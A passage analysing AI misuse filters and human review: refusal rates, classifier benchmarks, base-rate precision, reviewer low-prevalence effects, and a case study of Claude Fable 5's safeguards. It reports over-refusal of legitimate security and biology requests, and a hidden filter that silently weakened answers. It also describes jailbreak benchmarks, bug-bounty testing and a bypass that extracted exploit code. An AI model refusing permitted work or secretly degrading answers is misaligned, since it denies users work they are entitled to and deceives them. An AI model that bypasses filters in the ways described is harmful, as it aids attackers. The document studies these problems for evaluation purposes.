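The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes it more useful than any test-set figure. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The refusal rate also limits precision, because correct refusals can't outnumber the misuse that exists. If 1 query in 10,000 sought help with such weapons, at most 20% of refusals would be correct, and if 1 in a million did, at most 0.2% would be. For half the refusals to be correct, at least 1 query in 4,000 would have to be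 misuse, which seems very high for such weapons.

### Requests from student defenders

Computer security has the same problem as graduate-level chemistry, because defenders routinely write about attacks. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, collected 2,390 requests from a student competition. The students had to defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate and every refusal was a false positive. The refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate filter. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, date from 2024, so their refusal rates may not match those of current models.

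The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack), 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and none of the requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

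Students who said they were authorized were refused more often. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same requests fell to 13.7%. Such a claim proves little, which is a reason to ignore it rather than count it against the user.

Attack vocabulary explains few of the refusals, although the 2.72 figure has received the most attention. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained these words, and that those requests accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also found that the listed words and claims of authorization predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them well. Removing a list of trigger words from the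 models' training would therefore do little to reduce these refusals.

The study counted refusals with software that marked any response containing phrases such as "I can't help" or "potentially malicious". A useful answer about a suspicious file could easily include the second phrase, so the refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses and counted only 70 refusals, while the software had counted 100. They conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

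The reported agreement between the software and the researchers implies that 35 of the 100 responses marked as refusals were not refusals, and that 5 of the 100 unmarked ones were. If those proportions held in the full set, correcting the errors would remove about 102 false refusals and add about 105 missed ones, so the overall rate would stay near 12%. The rates for single tasks could still be wrong in either direction. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that counting vague answers would raise it, but the paper's figure already includes vague answers.

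The study included no attackers, so it can't show how much misuse this caution prevented. It does show that the burden falls unevenly. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests would have counted every one of these refusals as a success.

### Commercial filters against general models

Companies that don't build their own classifiers can buy a filter or ask a general language model to classify requests. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared the two options in a benchmark called BELLS. They used 990 plain prompts, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. They tested five specialised filters and asked six general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

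All six general models beat all five filters on the overall score. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best filter, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and itself relied on a general model, GPT-3.5. Some filters detected only the disguise. LLM Guard caught 79.9% of disguised harmful requests but 0.2% of plain ones, so it would usually let through a direct question about making a bomb. (The paper's main table seems to have these two columns swapped, since its breakdown of plain requests by category matches the other column.) *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post with the same title as the paper, adds that filters of this type flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template.

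The score gives half its weight to avoiding false positives on plain harmless prompts and a quarter each to catching plain and disguised harmful ones. A filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5, which helps explain how LLM Guard got 0.70. Ranking by precision at a low base rate would give a different order. GPT-4 caught 86.6% of plain harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 58. DeepSeek V3 came fifth, but it caught 76.4% and wrongly flagged 0.7%, a ratio of about 109, so at the same base rate the odds that a flag is correct would be almost twice as high. However, there were only about 330 harmless prompts, so the gap between 0.7% and 1.5% is only two or three prompts.

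Some of the specialised filters were built only to detect jailbreaks, but the researchers also tested them on plain requests because, they argue in the post, a filter in real use has to handle both. Waibl and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first one, dropped this requirement in BELLS-O and mostly tested each specialised system on its main task. They also included newer filters, and the general models no longer led on plain requests. The best dedicated filter, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

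General models still did better on disguised requests. When the request inside a jailbreak template was harmless, the typical specialised filter flagged it 50.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the typical general model. These figures depend on labelling such requests harmless, but a company could reasonably treat any attempted jailbreak as misuse.

### Recalculating precision at a realistic base rate

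Few misuse benchmarks convert their results into the precision a live service could expect. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides a good model from another field. It tests tools that look for fabricated or inaccurate references in scientific papers. About 54% of the entries in its main test set are faulty, but after reporting the two error rates, Kim and colleagues calculate precision on the assumption that 2% of references are faulty.

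On the test set, about 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags are correct, and about 71% of GPT-5.1's. If only 2% of references were faulty, these figures would fall to 16.3% and 4.0%, so an editor who checked GPT-5.1's flags would find about 24 false alarms for each real fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best precision of the independent tools but misses more than half of the faulty references. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a tool based on how serious a miss would be, how serious a false alarm would be and how much time reviewers have. They leave their own tool out of the ranking because they developed it alongside the benchmark.

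They also repeat the calculation for base rates from 0.5% to 30%. The lower rates are important because 2% may be too high. An audit found fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 papers (about 1.1%) accepted at a large AI conference, and the share of individual references that were fabricated would be much lower. At a base rate of 0.5%, GPT-5.1's precision is 1.0%.

The same method works on BELLS-O. The table uses the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000. The last column shows how far precision could vary given the uncertainty in each filter's false-positive rate.

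| Filter | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at an assumed 1 in 10,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (strict mode) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.7–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 3.0% | 0.5–9% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 94% | 0.04% | 0.04–0.06% |

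On the test set, 94% of Lakera Guard's flags are correct, but at the assumed base rate it would raise more than 2,000 false flags for each correct one. The range for Qwen3Guard is so wide because the test included only 300 harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged none of them, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. The test therefore can't distinguish a nearly perfect filter from one whose flags are almost all false. If misuse made up 1 in 100 requests instead, gpt-oss-120b's precision would be about 76%.

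### What carries over to a live service

Model rankings carry over better than false-positive rates. When Kim and colleagues reworded the instructions to four models, a model's false-positive rate changed by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Rankings still go out of date. Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the main test set rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, which Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the hosted service. Instructions can also affect models unequally. Waibl and colleagues gave every general model the same one-line prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 points more accurate with a longer one.

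Differences between fields are useful even when the exact percentages are not, because a company that knows its filter performs poorly on graduate-level chemistry or system hardening can look for blocked users in those fields.

An average false-positive rate measured in testing can hold in live use if developers set the threshold on text that resembles live queries. Cunningham and colleagues set their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live queries. Tehabsim and colleagues' detector failed because its threshold came from curated prompts. Precision doesn't carry over from testing, so a company has to check a sample of its own flags to measure it.

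Fixed tests also can't show how misusers will adapt. In Sharma and colleagues' 2025 study, attackers found no universal jailbreak against the strict early version. In Cunningham and colleagues' later comparison, four of the attackers' methods got the 2025-type system to answer all the target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after 27 hours of work on average. No attacker in the paid programme found a method that got the two-stage system's answers to match an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

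A successful bypass may still give the attacker worse answers. In tests of two methods of splitting up requests and disguising answers, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce answer quality less, because the reduction already varies so much between methods.

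## Experiments on human reviewers who rarely see a real case

Escalation is worthwhile only if the human reviewer corrects the machine's mistakes. In the running example, the reviewer would read 10,089 flagged conversations, 90 of them misuse, so "harmless" would be the right answer more than 99% of the time. Psychologists have studied similar work for decades, with students searching pictures for tools, radiologists reading breast scans and volunteers judging faces. These are laboratory tasks or other occupations, so the percentages from these studies probably won't carry over exactly to people who review chatbot conversations.

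### Missing what is rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered pictures, somewhat like those on an airport X-ray screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The false alarm rate was 0.03%. Researchers call the rise in misses as targets become rarer the *low-prevalence effect*.

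In the running example, 0.9% of flagged conversations are misuse, which is close to the hardest of these conditions. A reviewer who missed 30% of the real cases would clear about 27 of the 90 that were flagged, so the whole system would find 63 of the original 100. Using the decision rule's earlier loss values, sending a flagged conversation to this reviewer has an expected loss of about 2.9, compared with 0.99 for refusing it outright.

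When targets are rare, people seem to give up a search sooner and require more evidence before they call something a target. Requiring more evidence is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad, because rarity makes an ambiguous object less likely to be a target. But it is the wrong adjustment when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many misses happened only because people pressed the wrong key. They ran a similar search with 20 young adults and let half of them correct their previous answer. In that group, rarity no longer had a significant effect on misses, so people had often noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. However, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that letting people correct mistakes did not remove the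 effect in harder searches.

Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their volunteers spent three seconds or less. A misuse reviewer handling 25 cases an hour would spend even longer on each one. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) then reported a test of radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 breast scans with confirmed or later-visible cancers, and 50 normal ones, to the normal workload of a hospital practice, where about 1% of scans then showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session.

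| Share of missed targets | Half of items are targets | 10% are | 1–2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, answers final | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, last answer correctable | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | not tested | 30% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers at work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the share of scans that showed cancer, so that share may not account for the whole difference in results. But the radiologists believed that the scans at work belonged to real patients, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the misses.

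The people reading the scans also wrongly called for further tests on 20% of the normal scans at work, far above the false-alarm rate in the picture searches. A misuse reviewer with the same 20% false-alarm rate and 30% miss rate would confirm 63 of the 90 real cases and about 2,000 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Review would raise precision only from 0.9% to about 3%.

The effect also depends on how rare each kind of target is. In a phone game about airport security, players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of this gap may reflect practice, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. The same pattern could occur in a misuse queue, where a reviewer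 who confirms spam every hour may overlook the year's only request for help with a nerve agent.

Some training doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rarer. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, people missed 13% of matching prints when matches were common and 29% when matches and non-matches were equally frequent. Trainees did not differ significantly from novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials.

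### Widening the category

Scarcity can also lead people to label too many things as misuse. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that as clear examples of a category became rare, people began to count milder ones. In one study, participants judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. After 200 faces, the researchers began showing some participants fewer threatening ones. By the end, these participants were calling faces threatening that they would have judged harmless at the start, while participants whose mix of faces stayed the same did not change their judgments.

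The same thing happened in a written task much closer to misuse review. Participants acted as members of a research ethics board and judged 240 study proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became scarce, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the shift in simpler experiments, where people judged whether dots were blue or purple. Telling participants that blue dots would become rarer did not stop it, and neither did telling them to be consistent or paying them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, participants' category of blue shrank. Nobody tested these countermeasures on the faces or the proposals, so reviewers with a detailed written policy might resist the shift better.

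Requests like the login-page one are misuse review's equivalent of the ambiguous proposals. In the earlier example with 3,585 flags, 2,500 of them indeterminate, reviewers who confirm all 90 clear cases and 10% of the indeterminate ones report 340 cases of misuse. If a drop in clear cases elsewhere in their queue leads them to confirm 20% of the indeterminate ones, they report 590, and measured precision rises from 9.5% to 16.5% although these users' behavior hasn't changed. This shift also makes it harder to estimate the base rate by reviewing a sample of flags, because a wider definition of misuse could partly hide a real fall in it.

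### Which error to expect

When targets become rare, people miss them in some experiments and see extra ones in others. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the difference to whether people learn if their answers were right. In their analysis, 51 volunteers judged blue and purple dots while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. The volunteers called fewer borderline dots blue when they got feedback after every answer, and more when they got none. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results.

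Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves answering "no" more often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter.

Misuse reviewers get lopsided feedback because a wrongly banned user may appeal, but a misuser they wrongly cleared won't complain. This could make reviewers too reluctant to confirm misuse. They usually get no feedback at all on cases that depend on intent they can't see, and participants in the experiments widened the category when they got no feedback.

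Feedback can't be the whole explanation, since Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers received none and still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. They had to find a recognisable tool among other objects, whereas the dots were in plain view but hard to classify. Finding one incriminating sentence in a 200-message conversation is more like searching for the tool, and judging a short ambiguous request is more like classifying a borderline dot. The same reviewer could therefore overlook clear misuse in long conversations and judge ambiguous short ones too harshly.

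### How far people and AI labelers agree

One reviewer's judgment is noisy. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses 1.25 million comments from news sites, most of them rated by four crowd workers. It counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. A rater picked at random flagged between 6% and 10% of the comments that most of the other raters considered harmless, depending on the wording.

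Because toxic comments are rare, even those low rates would put roughly two in five of this rater's flags at odds with the majority, assuming the rater caught every toxic comment. Rarity has the same effect on a classifier's flags. Company reviewers with training and a shared policy may agree more than crowd workers do about rudeness.

Moderators' actions can also differ greatly from what the rules imply. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, used classifiers to flag comments on 97 popular Reddit communities and crowd workers to check a sample of them against eight widely shared norms. Volunteer moderators had removed about one in twenty of the violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. Moderators often see only what users report, and some communities permit content that others ban, so these low rates aren't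 a measure of bad judgment. They do make the list of removed comments a poor guide to how much abuse a platform contains.

Companies increasingly use AI models as labelers, partly because people are slow and inconsistent. In Yue and Vance's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of the comments as toxic, and Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Even if Haiku had caught every comment the crowd considered toxic, its false-positive rate would be about 16%, and at least 65% of its flags would be false by the crowd's standard. Among comments that opened a discussion thread, the measured false-positive rate was 18.5%.

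Much of the excess came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Showing Haiku the comment being replied to did not solve the problem.

When the researchers had Haiku label a sample again, only 2.4% of its flags changed. This consistency doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake about the same kind of comment. Asking several people can average out their individual quirks, but asking one model several times mostly repeats its errors. Overall agreement scores don't reveal these errors either. When Yue and Vance made seven models flag the same share of comments, the two Claude models agreed best with the crowd but gave the most distorted picture of whether discussions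 become more toxic as they go on.

The bias toward over-flagging "you" may not affect misuse review, because Haiku did not show it in a set of conversations between people and chatbots. People had marked 39.2% of the turns in that set as unsafe, so the set can't show how people or models perform when misuse is rare.

### Remedies and their tested effects

The simplest remedy is to raise the share of real cases in the reviewers' queue. Suppose the second automated check from the running example runs before human review and passes on 81 real cases and 100 harmless ones, so that nearly half the queue is misuse. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rate of 7%, reviewers would find 75 cases, compared with 63 if they read all 10,089 flags, even though the check had discarded nine real cases. If the check instead passes on 2,000 harmless conversations, the share of real cases is only 4%, and reviewers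 would find between 57 and 68. That is about as many as they would find by reading all the flags, with a fifth of the reading.

Companies could also plant known cases of misuse in reviewers' queues. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and telling screeners when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. For every five ordinary displays, the students saw one with a planted target and then received feedback. In a version with two possible targets, the share of targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

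Planted targets helped students find only targets of the same kind. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew students' eyes toward similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. Planted ransomware requests might therefore help reviewers notice ransomware but not a new kind of fraud.

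Planted cases also need a known label. If a company plants the login-page request and marks "misuse" as the right answer, reviewers learn the company's default from the feedback but nothing about the users who send such requests. Planting clear cases could still help keep the category stable. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with shapes, people who started with a round of feedback did not widen the category afterwards.

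In *double review*, two people judge each case separately. This would reduce a 30% miss rate to 9% if their errors were independent, but they often aren't. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which one searcher tended to miss what the other had missed, and Becker and colleagues describe the results on double review as mixed. Chen and Howe compared double review with planted cases at the same workload. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

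With simulated tumours, people in the planted-case arrangement found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless spot was about the same, so Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each of their two experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar trade-off in earlier research. Of seven remedies, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A company might accept more false alarms if review leads to a fallback, but not if it leads to a ban.

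Showing reviewers the machine's score involves a different trade-off. The score contains information they could use, but a reviewer who simply follows it repeats the classifier's errors and adds no check. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had computer-generated marks on their scans and still missed 30% of the cancers, although the study did not compare scans with and without marks. Reviewers could record a judgment before seeing the score, as with the account history, but they would still know the conversation had been flagged. Hiding that too would mean mixing in unflagged conversations, which would make real cases even rarer.

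Asking reviewers a different question can help with part of their job. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. The effect came back when another team added a second step that asked whether the chosen item was a target. Reviewers could use the first kind of question to choose which conversations in a batch to investigate, but a ban or a police report still requires a yes-or-no decision.

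## Blocking in real time: what Claude Fable 5's filters did to ordinary users

When a filter acts while the user is waiting, there is no time for human review, so the company's default for ambiguous requests takes effect at once. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 with filters that blocked ambiguous requests by default. By the end of November, Anthropic had apologised for one filter, tightened another after the US government intervened, loosened several, and paused the general release of new top models until its filters improved.

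Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted organizations. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly rather than wait until they were more precise, and that it planned to narrow them later. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user was notified.

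### Four categories and a margin

In July Anthropic published a fuller list of examples for its four categories of cybersecurity request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized test attacks, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
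| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The categories rank activities by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as disguising code to test whether their own antivirus software detects it. Anthropic blocks these anyway because attackers gain far more from them.

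The distinction between the two kinds of vulnerability finding is hard to apply. A request to find the weaknesses in some code could turn up a flaw that any scanner would report or one that only a top expert would notice, and nobody knows which until the model has analyzed the code. The distinction also shifts as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, the company would have rated the incident as severe, but the same output today would give an attacker nothing new.

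The safety margin allows for errors in this sorting. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a plain request for an exploit scores 0.9. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 0.5, to 0.4, gets the request past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. A weaker jailbreak that lowers scores by only 0.1 gets past the stricter filter only with requests that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and nearly all of those are harmless. But the stricter filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's unusually wide margin would frustrate users.

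The filters resisted attacks well at launch. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defenses. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. All these tests used harmful requests, so they don't measure how many harmless ones the filters blocked.

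### Under 5% of sessions, but 36% of exam questions

Anthropic reported on the day of release that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Given that timing, the sessions must have come from earlier, more limited use.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an outside test in which testers took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and sent each question separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

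| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how muscles recover after exercise.

Both figures can be right because the two samples contain very different mixtures of subjects. Half of the test questions came from biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and the filters blocked 72% of those. Suppose only 6% of ordinary sessions include one such question and nothing else triggers a filter. At the same block rate, about 4.3% of sessions would involve a fallback, which is within Anthropic's figure. Someone revising for a biology exam would still lose access to Fable 5 on most questions, while a philosophy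 student might never see a notice.

The 36% is therefore no better than the 5% as a general false-positive rate, since a different choice of subjects could have raised or lowered it. The rates for single subjects are more useful, though each rests on only 15 questions. The filters blocked four more questions in high-school biology than in virology, a result the testers emphasize, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the two subjects had the same block rate. The testers warn that Anthropic can retune the filters at any time, so their results describe one configuration.

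Whether the 43 blocks were errors depends on the label used. All 43 requests were harmless exam questions, but Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, and by that standard the filters did roughly what the company intended. The fallback figure is just as ambiguous. If one session in 10,000 involved serious misuse and 5% of sessions led to a fallback, at most 0.2% of the fallbacks would have stopped serious misuse.

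The zero for computer security is misleading too, because the questions were about concepts and professionals mostly ask for help with tasks. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8 during his first tests. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign, so by its own standard those reroutings were probably false positives. Lee described only his own early experience and gave no rate.

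Some blocks were plain mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, which is true for someone chatting in the app but matters less for software that calls the model directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, explains that the developer interface blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. In the outside test, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code returned an error for each blocked question instead of an answer from the older model. The testers point out that one such error can halt a whole group of cooperating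 agents. The loss from a wrong flag, which the cost rule needs as an input, therefore varied widely with how people reached the model.

### The filter that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a filter that the launch announcement did not mention. Anthropic wrote in the first version of the system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage on his blog. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and Anthropic would not notify the user. It would weaken the answers by editing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or lightly retraining the model.

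The company did this because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards, although it admitted it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the filter would have weakened the responses to at least 30% of their requests. Large AI developers probably send far more than average, which would make the affected share of their requests smaller.

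Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters, even though they seemed very sensitive. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and he suspected that the measure was meant more to protect Anthropic's lead than to improve safety. He asked why the company didn't downgrade such requests openly.

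Anthropic agreed to do that late on June 10, the day after the launch. Willison quotes its apology, in which the company called the hidden filter "the wrong tradeoff", and its explanation that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden filter more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

A hidden filter can catch fewer harmless requests than a visible one. If users see a notice after each blocked request, they can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, and so learn where the filter's boundary lies. If that boundary sits close to the requests Anthropic wants to stop, a small change of wording is enough to get past it. Anthropic then has to widen the filter to catch reworded versions, which also catches more harmless requests. With a hidden filter, users can't easily tell a deliberately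 weakened answer from an ordinary poor one, so they learn much less from probing and the filter can stay narrow.

But the secrecy that kept false positives rare also made each one more harmful. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can use another model, while one who gets a silently weakened answer may build on it. A visible filter that wrongly flagged ten times as many requests would still do less harm overall if each hidden mistake were more than ten times as harmful as a visible one. Nobody outside the company could have checked the claim of very few false positives, because affected users couldn't know they had anything to report. In the revised system card, Anthropic wrote that the visible filter should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, but it gave no new percentage in that passage.

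Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### The Amazon bypass and the new classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

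According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic officials told the administration that the bypass technique was relatively simple, worked with other models and did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report, which Anthropic had shared with her.

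Anthropic later published test results that support this view. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. On this account, the researchers had bypassed only the safety margin, which gave them access to routine defensive work but not to the dangerous abilities. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders could repeat them with publicly available models.

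Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in the report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how much more often. That increase matters more to ordinary users than the 99% figure, since nearly all coding requests are harmless and the technique gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who tried 100 times would probably succeed at least once, although so many blocked attempts would also make the account conspicuous. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

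The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Letting one borderline request through had badly hurt the company, for reasons that had little to do with what an attacker could have done with the answer. A company that learns this lesson will set its blocking threshold lower than the danger to the public justifies, and its filters will block more harmless users as a result.

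The government also lacked an agreed way to judge how bad the bypass was, as Anthropic acknowledged. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company began drafting a scale that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack
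- how easily an attacker could find it

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, unless the assessors decide that the formula understates the danger. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would probably score at or near the bottom of the scale. The scale deserves some suspicion because Anthropic drafted it just after its own model failed, but outsiders can test the first criterion.

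### Loosening the filters

Anthropic's August update cut fallbacks on biology requests by about 85% in the company's own testing. It mainly helped people with everyday health and study questions, such as what a lab result means. If the mix of requests stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were on requests that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later.

When it explained the update, Anthropic defended the original filter with two arguments. Waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for the many people who never ask about biology. Beneficial and harmful biology can also look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic argued that sophisticated actors, including states with weapons programmes,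 know how to present dangerous work as this kind of ordinary research.

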